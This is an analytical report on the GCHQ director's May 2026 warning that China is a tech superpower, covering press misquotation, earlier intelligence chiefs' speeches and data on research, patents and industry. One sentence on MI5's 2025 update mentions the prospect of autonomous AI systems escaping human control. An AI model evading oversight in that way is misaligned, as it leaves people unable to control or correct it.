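# The GCHQ director's May 2026 warning on China and the West's "narrowing window" in technology

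## What did the GCHQ director say about China and technology?

On 27 May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said in a public lecture that China was "a tech superpower" and that the United Kingdom and its allies had a "narrowing window" to stay ahead in technology and data. News agencies reported the remark abroad within hours. Several presented it as a warning about a race with China in artificial intelligence, which is only partly supported by what she said.

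GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters) is the UK's agency for cyber security and signals intelligence, which is the interception and analysis of communications and other electronic signals. It began after the First World War as the Government Code and Cypher School and broke German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Its main site is now in Cheltenham. It works alongside MI5, the domestic security service, and MI6, the foreign intelligence service. CyberScoop's *UK spy chief labels AI ‘unstoppable force’ with offensive, defensive ramifications* describes it as the largest of Britain's spy agencies.

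The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), now ten years old, defends the UK against cyberattack and is the part of GCHQ that deals most with the public. The website that carries its *Understanding the threat* (2026) has separate advice for families, the self-employed, companies and public bodies, and help for people who have already suffered an attack. This work explains why the GCHQ director talked so much about businesses and household passwords in the lecture.

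The Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of UKUSA, the signals intelligence agreement that Britain and the United States made in 1946. Keast-Butler traced the alliance back to 1941, when Alastair Denniston, GCHQ's first director, showed American visitors to Bletchley Park what his codebreakers could do. The Record's *Russia conducting daily attacks on UK 'from seabed to cyberspace'* pointed out that this was ten months before Pearl Harbor.

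Keast-Butler, a mathematician who has spent three decades in national security, became director in 2023 and is the first woman to hold the post. She was previously deputy director general of MI5, according to The Stack. She was still running GCHQ in December 2026, when *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow* (Martin, 2026) quoted her on a senior appointment.

The director gave the warning in the first GCHQ Annual Lecture, in the Fellowship Auditorium at Bletchley Park. Sims reported in *UK stands at “moment of consequence” warns GCHQ director* that directors will use the lecture each year to set out the agency's view of the threats facing the country. The audience included computing experts, diplomats, journalists and senior officials, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The lecture came in the 80th anniversary year of the UKUSA agreement, while President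 Donald Trump's treatment of allies was straining relations between London and Washington. The director spent a good part of the lecture defending partnership with the Americans.

### The advance extracts and the delivered text

GCHQ gave journalists extracts before the lecture. The Independent's *Spy chief to warn of ‘relentless’ Russian cyber attacks on UK* (2026) appeared at 12:01 a.m. London time on the day of the lecture, and other outlets also published their stories before Keast-Butler spoke. GCHQ later put the lecture online "as delivered". ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) also carries the full text, and Newnham College's *Newnham codebreakers cited in GCHQ lecture* quotes the opening in the same words. The table compares the delivered text with the extracts printed in Bloomberg's *China closing cyber gap with West,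 Britain’s spy chief warns*.

| Passage | Advance extracts | Delivered text |
|---|---|---|
| The window | A "narrowing window for the UK and allies to stay ahead", with no field named | Almost the same phrase, applied to "technology and data" |
| China | "a science and tech superpower", with sophisticated capabilities "across their intelligence, cyber and military agencies" | "a tech superpower with sophisticated cyber, intelligence and military capabilities" |
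| The shifting ground | "the ground beneath our feet is shifting", linked to rapid advances in AI | The same phrase, straight after a remark about frontier AI exposing flaws in technology that society relies on |

Bloomberg, The Independent and Computer Weekly's *UK has ‘narrowing window’ to stay ahead of tech threats* printed the extract's sentence on China before the lecture, as words she was going to use. Some reports written afterwards also used it, although the delivered text has a different sentence on China. LBC's *AI is ‘unstoppable force’ that the UK must harness for good* gave it as something "the audience was told". Fortune's *The U.K.’s top spy says the window to stay ahead of China* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) printed it as speech. It quoted her line about warfare becoming automated, which is in the delivered text, and then had her "adding" the extract's China sentence. In the delivered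 text, another sentence comes between the warfare line and the one on China.

CyberScoop wrote of China's arrival as a "tech superpower", the term used in the delivered text. Newsday kept "science and technology" and put only "superpower" in quotation marks.

The audience probably heard the delivered text rather than the extract, though press quotes leave some doubt. The Record, reporting from Bletchley Park, quoted her as calling China a "science and tech superpower with sophisticated intelligence, cyber and military capabilities", which starts like the extract and ends like the delivered text. In the delivered text, AI also helps GCHQ find needles in haystacks "faster than ever before", while both LBC and Newsday have "quicker". Either she strayed a little from her script or reporters were working from a slightly earlier draft. The published text is the best record of what she said, but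 it may be wrong by a word here and there.

"Tech superpower" is a smaller claim than one that also includes science. A country can be strong in research without being especially good at turning it into products, networks or weapons, and the reverse is also possible. Someone testing the smaller claim would look at industry and deployment before counting scientific papers. The extract also attributed China's sophistication to the agencies of the Chinese state, whereas the delivered text attributes it to China as a whole. GCHQ gave no reason for either change, and a speechwriter may have just wanted a shorter sentence.

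### The passage in order

Early in the lecture, Keast-Butler said that Britain had always had a part in developing the science that shapes the world, and that GCHQ was among the global leaders in cyber, AI, quantum technology and telecommunications. But she warned that in "technology and data" there was "a narrowing window for the UK and our allies to stay ahead".

In the delivered text, the director then makes three observations that the audience would recognise from the news. The first is that warfare is becoming more automated and more dependent on data and AI, in conflicts "from Ukraine to Iran". The second is that technology companies are releasing AI products at a remarkable pace, with consequences nobody can foresee, while hostile actors turn algorithms into weapons in ways that stop just short of conventional war. The third is that China is now a tech superpower.

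These remarks give only limited support to the claim that the window is narrowing. The remark on warfare makes a technological lead more important, since whoever is behind in data and automation will fight at a disadvantage, but it has no bearing on who is ahead or whether the gap is closing. The remark on AI companies concerns how fast they are moving. The most advanced AI work takes place at a few companies in the United States and China, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes, so a fast pace could lengthen the American lead as easily as shorten it, depending on which country's companies are improving faster. Only the sentence on China mentions a rival. Its "now" implies that China has risen, which is a reason to think a lead is shrinking, but the sentence doesn't indicate how fast China is gaining, or on whom.

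In her lecture, Keast-Butler gave a judgement and illustrated it with three examples. The lecture was not an intelligence assessment, and she may have had classified evidence that she could not use in public.

She then called data a strategic asset whose value grows as AI gets better at using it. She went on to discuss the NCSC, Denniston again, the wartime codebreaking machines, and the AI Safety Summit that governments and technology companies had held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Her remark that the ground was shifting, "and shifting fast", came after all this, more than 300 words after her remark about the window. She made it while discussing frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. She had just said that these models were "rapidly unearthing fault lines" in technologies that people use every day. In other words, AI had become good at finding the software flaws through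 which attackers get in. In her next sentence, she concluded that cyber security had never been more important.

The danger in that part of the lecture is that everyone's software has flaws and a new tool finds them quickly. China does not come up there, and the danger would be the same if China were ten years behind.

### How the window became an AI race

The extracts contained a few short quotations and little of the text between them, so reporters had to connect the quotations themselves. The Independent attributed the narrowing window to the speed of technological progress, then mentioned China in the next sentence, and AI and the shifting ground right after that. Reuters' *Britain faces 'moment of consequence' as threats from adversaries mount*, also written in advance, began with a narrowing window to stay ahead in "the race to harness technology". It later linked the shifting ground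 to the challenge of staying ahead of the competition, "not least from China".

After the lecture, Holden's report for the same agency, *UK and allies have narrowing window to stay ahead in tech race*, was more specific about the race, describing it as one "to develop AI and other technology". He kept the sentence linking the shifting ground to competition with China, which now appeared under a subheading about the unstoppable force of AI. The report ends with the director's actual sentence, including "technology and data", so readers who finished it could see what she had said. She used the verb "harness" herself several times, but the word "race" does not appear in the delivered text.

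Other outlets described the window differently. Newsday reported that advances in AI leave a narrowing window to stay ahead "of countries such as China". Bloomberg reported that Western nations were running out of time to keep their technological edge over China, under a headline about a cyber gap. Quiroz-Gutierrez added Russia to the countries that the West must stay ahead of. Computing's *West faces 'narrowing window' to counter Russia and China threats* presented the window partly as a chance to counter hostile states, which is different from keeping a technological lead. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats* was closest to the director's wording, describing a narrowing window "to stay ahead on technology" without naming an opponent.

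The AI reading has some basis. Keast-Butler gave AI more time than any other technology, one of her three observations is about AI companies, and the reason she gave for caring about data was largely what AI can do with it. China is also the only country she named alongside the window as a technological power. An editor who summarized this as "AI race with China" made a reasonable inference, but it replaces a broad claim with a narrower one that is easier to test. Researchers can estimate how many months separate American and Chinese AI models, but nobody has a comparable figure for "technology and data", which also covers quantum computing, telecommunications and satellites.

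Computer Weekly made a smaller slip when it quoted "narrowing window" correctly at the top of its report but later wrote that Britain and its allies had "only a narrow window". A narrowing window can still be wide, and Keast-Butler did not say how wide this one was. The two phrases became easier to confuse in July, when Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, warned that nations had a "narrow window" to decide whether they would shape AI or be shaped by it. The Carnegie Endowment quotes the remark in a discussion of British AI policy. Narayan was talking only about AI and countries' power to influence it, and he did not mention a lead over anyone.

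### China in the rest of the lecture

Beyond the superpower sentence, Keast-Butler referred to China four times, always briefly.

The first came in the passage on data, where she called data a strategic asset and said that others recognised this, and that "China certainly does". She did not explain what China was doing about it. CyberScoop took her to mean that China sees what AI can do with huge amounts of data, which fits her previous sentence.

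The director said China and Russia were investing heavily in space to support "both peace and war ambitions". She said over ten thousand new objects had gone into orbit since she took the job. She also mentioned reports that satellite imagery had supported Iranian attacks in the Gulf, but did not say whose satellites had supplied it.

She then spoke of a world of "big tech dominance and pervasive Chinese technology". This introduced her discussion of technology sovereignty, which she defined as a nation's "agency, ability and agility" to shape its own digital future. Her wording presents dependence on very large technology companies and dependence on China as parts of the same situation. It also presents Chinese equipment as already everywhere and something Britain has to manage. She rejected the idea of staying safe by shutting out foreign IT.

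Last, in a passage on European partners and NATO, she listed "China's widespread cyber operations" among the things the allies were working together to withstand. This was the only time she accused China of doing anything hostile, and she named no hacking group, victim or date. Computer Weekly added its own example, the Chinese group Volt Typhoon, which has targeted infrastructure operators in the US and Asia.

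The director spent much more of the lecture on Russia than on China, including an extended passage on what she called Russia's daily hybrid activity against Britain and Europe. ThePrint, The Independent and The Record all put Russia in their headlines, and someone who read only those stories might not have thought the speech was about China.

### What the claim leaves open

Keast-Butler's word "stay" implies that the UK and its allies already lead in technology and data. She also said that they are running out of time to keep that lead. She did not argue for either claim at length, and no one can check them without four missing details.

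It is unclear which countries the director meant when she described "the UK and our allies" as ahead. The phrase could mean the Five Eyes, NATO or a wider group, and she spoke warmly of the first two. The choice matters because any group that includes the United States can count American companies' achievements. Such a group could be well ahead of China even if Britain alone was behind.

The director named cyber, AI, quantum technology and telecommunications as GCHQ's strengths and later discussed space, but she did not say that the allies lead in all of these fields or that their lead is shrinking at the same rate in each. A lead in data is harder to define, because it could mean having more data, analysing it better or keeping it from others more effectively, and a country could easily do one of these without the others.

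She also did not quantify the lead. She gave figures elsewhere in the lecture, including an estimate, based on new intelligence, that almost half a million Russian soldiers had been killed in Ukraine.

Keast-Butler did not say when the window would close. It could close when China draws level, or earlier, when it becomes too late to prevent that. In the second case, even a comfortable lead today would not be reassuring, because the decisions that will preserve or lose it may have to be made years before China catches up. She seems to have meant something like the second. She praised Denniston for recruiting codebreakers in January 1939, months before the war, and she asked technology companies and the intelligence agencies to "anticipate and drive advancements, together, at the speed of the frontier". Near the end she said that the country must "go as fast as we can, but with our eyes wide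 open". The extracts that news agencies and newspapers had printed that morning did not include the second half of that sentence.

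## How had British intelligence chiefs described China's technology before?

Keast-Butler gave no earlier measurement to show whether the window was narrowing. The closest substitute is what British intelligence chiefs had said in public. Since 2021 they had repeatedly warned about Chinese technology, usually adding that Britain had to act at once. Their wording changed over that time, though less neatly than the phrase "now a tech superpower" suggests.

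### Who writes the rules: 2021 to 2023

Jeremy Fleming directed GCHQ from 2017 until Keast-Butler took over. His *Director’s 2021 Vincent Briscoe Lecture* (2021), given online to an audience at Imperial College London on 23 April 2021, contains much of what his successor would say in 2026. He said the West had historically driven and owned most technological development, but now "significant technology leadership is moving East". He said that "we are now facing a moment of reckoning", because unless the West acted, it would not shape or control the key technologies on which its prosperity and security would rely.

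Fleming compared the Russian threat to a flaw in a single phone app, which the owner can probably replace with another. He said China's size and technological weight gave it the potential to "control the global operating system". He worried more about who would write the rules for technology than about who had the best technology. Illiberal states could build their values into technical standards, the shared specifications that let equipment from different makers work together, and other countries might then depend on the result. His examples were smart cities that track residents and digital currencies that let governments intrude on people's lives.

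He called for alliances, innovation and skills, and for sorting technologies by how much control Britain needs over them. He said Britain should keep a very small number fully sovereign, such as some of the cryptography that protects its most sensitive information. For a broader set, it should encourage a variety of suppliers, typically from countries that share its values. For everything else, it should use its economic weight to get consumers a good deal and safe products. He said "pulling up the draw-bridge" was not an option. Five years later, Keast-Butler took essentially the same position when she rejected shutting out foreign IT and said sovereignty "doesn't have to mean 'made in the UK'".

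Richard Moore, then chief of MI6, gave his first major public speech on 30 November 2021. He said that adapting to China's rise was the "single greatest priority" for his service, according to extracts in HSToday. He was also concerned that China was exporting surveillance technology to other governments. These exports were a practical as well as a political problem for MI6, because its officers have to work undetected in cities with many Chinese cameras and sensors.

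Faulconbridge (2021), in *British MI6 spy chief warns the race is on*, reported that China and Russia were racing to master technologies such as AI and quantum computing. In the sentence he quoted, Moore spoke only of "our adversaries", who were "pouring money and ambition" into AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology. Moore was explaining why MI6 needed help from technology companies. *Human Intelligence in the Digital Age*, a summary of Moore's speech by the industry body techUK, does not mention AI in its points on China. As in 2026, the press linked China to an AI race more closely than the speaker had.

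As a remedy, Moore said MI6 should share its problems with outside companies and seek their help, because it could not match the scale of the global technology industry. In an interview the same day, covered in the BBC's *MI6 boss warns of China 'debt traps and data traps'*, he said that a country that lets another state have critical data about its society will lose some of its sovereignty over time. He gave an example in Prague in July 2023. When China sold Covid vaccines abroad, he said, it often required the buyers to share their vaccination data, as The Record's *Head of MI6 warns that China is setting ‘data traps’ for partners* reported. This may be some of what Keast-Butler had in mind when she said, without explaining, that China "certainly" recognises data as a strategic asset.

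Fleming devoted most of his next big lecture to China. He gave it on 11 October 2022 at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. GCHQ released extracts beforehand, as it would in 2026, and Reuters' *Fear driving China's tech manipulation poses threat to all* (2022) used them to report what he "will say". The full text, Fleming's *If China is the Question, What is the Answer?* (2022), calls China a nation "evolving into a superpower on its own terms". It also has more evidence than any of the other speeches:

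- China's planned digital currency would let the state monitor its citizens, and might one day help it partly evade sanctions like those on Russia.
- The Communist Party had used "every lever" to make Chinese people and businesses adopt BeiDou, China's rival to the GPS satellite navigation system. Exports to more than 120 countries had BeiDou built into them.
- In 2018 China had put a set of internet standards called New IP to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. Fleming said it would fragment the internet and give governments more control. The proposal had not taken root, partly because of British opposition.
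- China had filed 43% of the world's patent applications in 2019.

Fleming said Chinese domination of technology was "not inevitable". He wanted Britain to invest heavily in fields such as quantum computing and to help offer poorer countries an affordable alternative to Chinese systems. He also wanted companies and universities to protect their own research.

### Threats and cooperation: 2024 and 2025

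Keast-Butler spoke at CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference, in Birmingham on 14 May 2024. "Russia and Iran pose immediate threats, but China is the epoch-defining challenge," she said in the speech, which the NCSC published as *CYBERUK 2024* (2024). GCHQ was by then devoting more resources to China than to any other mission. She also said that China wanted to shape global technology standards in its favour and was seeking dominance "within the next 10 to 15 years".

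In the same speech, she said that Britain wanted to work with China where both would benefit, including on AI safety. She said it mattered that China had signed the declaration on AI at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. She proposed resilience, partnerships and speed as remedies.

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said little about China as a technological rival in his annual update on 16 October 2025. *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025) lists cyber espionage, covert interference in public life, harassment of dissidents and a "steady stream" of attempts to lure British academics into passing on technology. That last item implies that Britain still has research worth stealing, but McCallum did not say who was ahead. He discussed AI separately, as a tool for terrorists and states and as a possible future danger if autonomous systems escape human control. He also saw good security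 reasons to keep "a substantive relationship with China". When reporters asked about the threat from China, he said Chinese state actors posed one "every day", according to The New Arab's *MI5 chief says China a daily threat to UK's security*.

Blaise Metreweli, Moore's successor at MI6, devoted one sentence to China in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025* (2025) before turning to Russia. She said that China would be central to this century's global transformation and that MI6 must keep the government informed about its rise. Elsewhere in the speech, she mentioned states racing for "tech supremacy", but she also argued that control of advanced technology was passing from states to corporations and sometimes to individuals.

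In May 2026, Keast-Butler cited both colleagues when describing a time of uncertainty and "a space between peace and war", which is Metreweli's phrase. She said that the three agencies "see the world in similar ways". Neither colleague had said that the West's technological lead was shrinking, so their speeches do not corroborate her claim that the window is narrowing.

### Where "science and technology superpower" comes from

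The advance extracts described China with a label that the British government had earlier chosen for Britain. In March 2021, a month before Fleming's Imperial lecture, Boris Johnson's government published *Global Britain in a Competitive Age*, a review of security, defence and foreign policy usually known as the Integrated Review. Johnson wrote in the foreword that Britain aimed to have "secured our status as a Science and Tech Superpower by 2030".

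The review then gave a rough test for this status. By 2030 Britain would be "at least third in the world in relevant performance measures" for research and innovation, with a "leading edge" in critical areas such as AI. The review did not list the measures, and it described Britain as "remaining" in that position. Although the review treated superpower status as a goal, a graphic in the same document already listed "a science and technology superpower" among the areas where Britain led the world. The supporting figures were fourth place in the Global Innovation Index, 99 Nobel laureates and 77 technology companies worth more than $1 billion each.

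King's College London's *The Integrated Review locked into an ambitious domestic strategy* pointed out that the whole review assumed Britain would become a science superpower, which made economic policy an unspoken part of security policy. In August 2022 a House of Lords committee warned that the phrase "science superpower" would become "just an empty slogan" unless ministers concentrated on delivery (UK Parliament, *Unfocused science and technology strategy risks “science superpower” becoming an empty slogan*, 2022). Krebs (2023) said in *Science and Technology Superpower (Science and Technology Committee Report) Debate* that some of the committee's witnesses thought Britain was already a science superpower, while others thought the phrase meaningless. RUSI's *Can the UK be a ‘Science and Technology Superpower’?* noted that Britain does not lead the world in research spending as a share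 of its economy and that its productivity is poor.

In the Integrated Review, "superpower" means a country in the top three on measures that nobody has specified, whereas the word usually suggests one of two or three states far ahead of the rest. China could therefore be a superpower in the Review's sense while the United States held a comfortable lead. The Foreign Secretary had described such a lead a year or so earlier in the UK Government's *The Foreign Secretary's Mansion House speech 2025* (2025), calling the United States "the world's leading technological power", first in biotechnology, AI and quantum.

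### What was new in May 2026

The clearest change is that China was "evolving into" a superpower in 2022 and "is now" one in 2026, at least in technology. But the chiefs had already described parts of this shift as under way or complete. Fleming said in 2021 that leadership was moving East, and Keast-Butler said in 2024 that China had built advanced cyber capabilities. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, has called China a "peer competitor in cyberspace". The outcome that Fleming and Keast-Butler fear, the West losing its control of key technologies or its lead in them, is still in the future.

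A less obvious change is in what the West stands to lose. Fleming, in both his lectures, and Keast-Butler, in her 2024 speech, warned about technical standards and values. The words "standards" and "values" don't appear in her 2026 lecture as ThePrint published it. She talked instead about staying ahead, which is a different problem because a country can have the best AI models while its rival's equipment and standards run most of the world's networks, or the other way round.

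Keast-Butler also did not mention cooperation with China in 2026, though she and McCallum had each previously made a point similar to Fleming's in 2022, that Britain wanted "to compete and to collaborate with a strong China". She recalled the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park but not that China had signed the declaration there. These omissions may mean little, since she spent only a few sentences on China. Her brevity also meant that she gave much less evidence for the boldest description of China's technology than Fleming had given for a milder one.

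### Did anyone check the earlier forecasts?

Most of the earlier warnings either had no deadline or had one that has not yet arrived.

| Source | Forecast or goal | Deadline | Public follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government, March 2021 | Britain at least third in science and innovation, with a leading edge in AI | 2030 | The Lords committee examined the policy in 2022 |
| Fleming, April 2021 | Without action, the West will not shape key technologies | None | None in Keast-Butler's two speeches |
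| Moore, in Faulconbridge, November 2021 | Ten years of technological progress could outstrip the past century's | About 2031 | Hard to test, as he gave no measure |
| Fleming, October 2022 | A digital currency might help China partly evade sanctions | None | None in Keast-Butler's two speeches |
| Keast-Butler, May 2024 | China seeks dominance in technology standards | 2034 to 2039 | Her 2026 lecture did not return to it |

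The agencies may well track in private how accurate their warnings prove. The nearest thing to a public check is Fleming's account of New IP, a Chinese plan that had so far failed. The case also shows why such warnings are hard to judge. If Britain and its allies blocked New IP because people like Fleming had raised the alarm, its failure supports the warning.

### A trend or a habit of speech?

Warnings every year or so, each a little stronger than the last, could result from a slow, real shift in technological power or from a habit among intelligence chiefs of telling audiences that the moment is critical. Each generation since 1945 has seen its own world as more dangerous and uncertain than the one before, according to a Centrum Balticum article that cites the language of past defence reviews.

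The GCHQ directors' warnings show signs of habit. Fleming spoke of a "moment of reckoning" in 2021 and "sliding door moments" in 2022. Keast-Butler said in 2024 that communications were at a "pivot point" and in 2026 that the country was at a "moment of consequence". Near the end of his RUSI lecture, Fleming said, "Our future strategic tech advantage rests on what we as a community do next." Nineteen months later, Keast-Butler, who had succeeded him as director, closed her 2024 speech with the same sentence, minus the word "strategic". The repetition probably owes more to speechwriters than to new intelligence.

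Other evidence is harder to attribute to speechwriting. GCHQ's decision to give China more resources than any other mission took people and money away from other work, which an agency is unlikely to do just to support a line in a speech. The chiefs also didn't all make the same claim. McCallum and Metreweli had good opportunities in late 2025 to say that China was catching up technologically, and neither did.

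Checking dated forecasts against what happened, including when the news is good, would help show whether the warnings reflect a real trend or a habit of warning. Repeating the same measurement at a later date would also help, because a figure can fall in a year when the rhetoric rises. Fleming's figure of 43% of patent applications could have started such a series, although it counts filings and does not measure the quality of the inventions. Keast-Butler did not update it in either speech.

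## Is China a science and technology superpower?

China's share of the world's patent applications, the measure Fleming cited, rose from 43% in 2019 to about 49% in 2025, based on the totals in Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026). That is a large share, but a full case for calling China a science and technology superpower would cover its research spending, its share of the best science, its inventions, how widely its industry uses new technology, and whether it controls technologies that other countries cannot do without.

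China is in the world's top three for total research spending, highly cited papers, patents and factory robots. That meets the British government's 2021 standard of "at least third in the world". China looks much weaker on control, because it can neither build nor buy the machines that make the most advanced chips.

### Research spending

The standard comparison of spending on research and development (R&D) comes from the OECD (2026), an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. In March 2026 it estimated that China and the United States each spent about $1 trillion in 2024, with China slightly ahead. Which country comes first depends on how statisticians convert yuan into dollars.

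An engineer's salary or a new laboratory costs less in China than in America, so the market exchange rate understates how much research a yuan buys. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this with the rate at which the same basket of goods would cost the same in both countries. The OECD gave three answers for 2024:

- At the latest PPP estimate, about 3.5 yuan to the dollar, China spent 102% of the American total.
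- At the 2020 PPP, 4 yuan to the dollar, it spent 90–95%.
- At market exchange rates, it spent about 50%.

The OECD generally prefers purchasing power parity (PPP) rates but warns that statisticians designed them for whole economies, not for research. A Chinese laboratory that imports a microscope pays the world price for it. China's real research effort is therefore somewhere between 50% and 100% of America's, and probably nearer the top, because wages make up much of the cost of research.

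China's National Bureau of Statistics claims less than the OECD's headline. It put the country's R&D spending at 3.93 trillion yuan in 2025, up 8.2%, but still called China the world's second-largest investor in R&D (Xinhua, *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025*, 2026). The total was 2.8% of GDP, just above the OECD average for the first time but 12th in the world. More than 80% of the money went on experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into products and processes, and about 7% went on basic research. This pattern fits "tech superpower", the label in Keast-Butler's delivered text, better than "science and technology superpower".

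How fast the gap is closing also depends on how the currencies are converted. China's R&D spending has grown by more than 12% a year after inflation since 2004, over three times the American rate, according to *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026) from ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies innovation policy. At market exchange rates, though, OECD figures show that China's spending was 8% of the American total in 2004, 44% in 2014 and 50% in 2024. On that measure, most of the catching up happened before 2014, partly because the yuan later lost value against the dollar.

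Companies' spending shows a more recent shift. ITIF (2026) compared investment by American and Chinese firms in nine advanced sectors, adjusting for the size of the two economies. American firms led in eight of the nine in 2014, but by 2024 they had lost the lead in four of those eight.

IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026) reported that governments in the OECD cut their research budgets by 2.7% in real terms in 2025, and that the US government cut its research budget by 7.8%. Meanwhile, 60 of the world's largest corporate investors in research spent 13.9% more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Software and computer hardware firms were far ahead of other sectors, and Nvidia and Meta were among the fastest growers. American digital technology is therefore not short of money. The government cuts will do the most harm in basic science, which companies seldom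 pay for, and the damage may take years to show.

### Highly cited papers

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, runs the Critical Technology Tracker, which is probably the best-known evidence for Chinese scientific dominance. For each of 74 technologies, ASPI gathers five years of research papers and keeps the 10% that other researchers cite most. It then divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so five authors get 20% each, and an author with jobs at two institutions passes 10% to each (ASPI, 2024). ASPI ranks the country with the most credit first in that technology.

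China led in 69 of the 74 technologies in 2021–2025, up from 66 in 2020–2024, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), an article on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist. China had overtaken the United States in natural language processing, genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy. Britain ranked in the top five for 40 technologies, down from 48, the biggest fall of any established research power.

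ASPI also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. It rates the risk "high" when the leading country publishes more than three times as much highly cited research as the runner-up and has at least eight of the world's top ten institutions in the field. China met both criteria in 41 technologies, up from 33. But engineers anywhere can read and use published papers, so "monopoly" is a strong word for a lead in publishing them.

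ASPI (2023) used the superpower label three years before it appeared in GCHQ's extracts, writing that China had laid the foundations to become the world's "leading science and technology superpower". ASPI also wrote in its March 2026 article, two months before the Bletchley lecture, that "the window for Western countries to reverse this trajectory is narrowing". The phrase is common, so the overlap may be a coincidence. But ASPI thinks the West has already fallen behind in research and is running out of time to recover, whereas Keast-Butler was describing the time left to keep a lead.

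China also ranks first in Springer Nature's Nature Index, which uses a different method. The index counts articles in 178 respected journals and conference proceedings, regardless of citations, and divides the credit for each article among its authors' institutions. In 2025 China's output rose by 22.4%, compared with 4.2% for the United States and 2.6% for Britain, which came fourth, according to Nature Index (2026). China led five of the seven subject areas, while the United States kept its lead in health sciences and social sciences. In chemistry, China produced 53% of the world total and the United States 15%, according to EHangzhou's *China leads latest Nature Index rankings, highlighting growing scientific strength* (2026).

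The 2026 edition was the first to include applied science, where Chinese institutions take the top 31 places. Including it increases China's total but did not cause the 22.4% rise, because the compilers added the new journals to the 2024 figures too. China had already passed the United States in 2023, under the old, narrower list of journals.

Both indexes measure research, but not what happens to it afterwards. In ASPI's newest results, Iran is in the top five for eight technologies and Japan for only three. Few engineers would say Iran is ahead of Japan technologically, and Japan's companies and inventors file more patents abroad than those of any country except the United States. Japan's low score may be an early sign of decline, since Japan was in the top five for ten technologies a decade ago. ASPI presents the tracker as a guide to a country's future level in a technology, not its present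 one.

*China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (You, 2026), a Nature article on ASPI's previous results, also discusses aircraft engines. In the copy of the article on e-mc2.gr, one critic says that many high-impact papers do not necessarily lead to good engineering, manufacturing capacity or commercial success. He uses engines as his example, even though China ranks first for research on advanced aircraft engines and has large state-owned aerospace firms.

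### Patents

Totals of patent applications are a poor guide to inventiveness because patent offices accept applications for trivial inventions as readily as for important ones. Chinese applicants filed 1.9 million applications in 2025, and Americans filed 489,766. AI may be making the totals even less informative. dpa-AFX's *Deutschland auf Platz fünf bei Patenten* reported that some patent offices had told the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that collects these figures, that more individuals were applying and more applications showed signs of AI authorship.

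Statisticians therefore look at where inventors file. A patent protects an invention only in the country or region that grants it, and each extra country means more fees, translation and legal work, so applicants seldom file abroad for inventions they think are worthless. WIPO's *Patents highlights* shows that counting only applications filed abroad changes the ranking for 2024. Americans filed 231,536 of these, the Japanese 181,963, the Chinese 123,714 and the British 29,290.

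Only 6.9% of Chinese patent applications were filed abroad, compared with about 46% of American ones. China's home market is so large that many inventors may not need protection elsewhere, but America's is also huge. But China's foreign filings grew 3.6-fold in the decade to 2024, while America's fell by 4.7% in 2024.

China also leads in international patent applications. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, an inventor can file one international application and decide later in which countries to pursue it. In 2025 Chinese applicants filed 73,718 of these and US applicants 52,617, according to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026). The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei was the largest applicant for the ninth year running.

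American applicants lead at the next stage of the process, though. To get a patent, a PCT applicant has to start a separate procedure at each national or regional office where it wants protection. American applicants started 178,256 of these procedures in 2024 and Chinese applicants 66,039. That is more than three for each American international application and about one for each Chinese one, although the procedures and applications counted in a given year cover partly different inventions because applicants can wait many months before choosing countries. China is clearly a major inventor, but its lead mostly disappears in counts of inventions that their owners pay to protect around the world.

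### Robots in factories

China's lead is clearest in the use of technology. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That was 20% more than in 2024. The United States came second with almost 38,500, followed by Japan (36,219), South Korea (30,000) and Germany (just under 25,000).

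These figures count machines, so a simple robot that moves boxes adds as much to the total as one that welds car bodies to within a fraction of a millimetre. They also partly reflect the size of Chinese manufacturing. A country can lead in using a technology that others supply, and foreign firms still sold 45% of the robots that China installed. Chinese makers' share of their home market fell from 57% in 2024 to 55%, even though their sales rose 15%.

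### Quantum technology and space

Besides AI, Keast-Butler mentioned quantum technology and space. In quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to attempt calculations that ordinary computers cannot manage, the United States still leads ASPI's research ranking. This was one of the eight first places the United States held in the results You described, and it was not among the three that China took in 2026. The top-ranked institution is Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. The allies therefore lead in quantum computing research, though highly cited papers don't measure how well each country's quantum computers work.

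China leads ASPI's ranking for small satellites, which is based on research papers. Until the 2026 update, the European Union ranked ahead of China when ASPI counted the EU as one country. China is far behind in deploying satellites, however. SpaceX, an American company, operates more than half of the working satellites in orbit.

### Chipmaking equipment

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer circuits. Most chip production relies on deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The finest layers of the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The Vietnamese news site Soha explains in *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* that US-led export restrictions prevent China from buying these machines.

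Chinese companies are trying to build their own EUV equipment. In autumn 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up founded two years earlier by alumni of a Tsinghua University laboratory, showed a prototype EUV light source at a trade fair in Shanghai. The company says the source produces more than 15 watts and that 90% of its components are Chinese. ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018 and is aiming for 1,000 watts, according to Soha.

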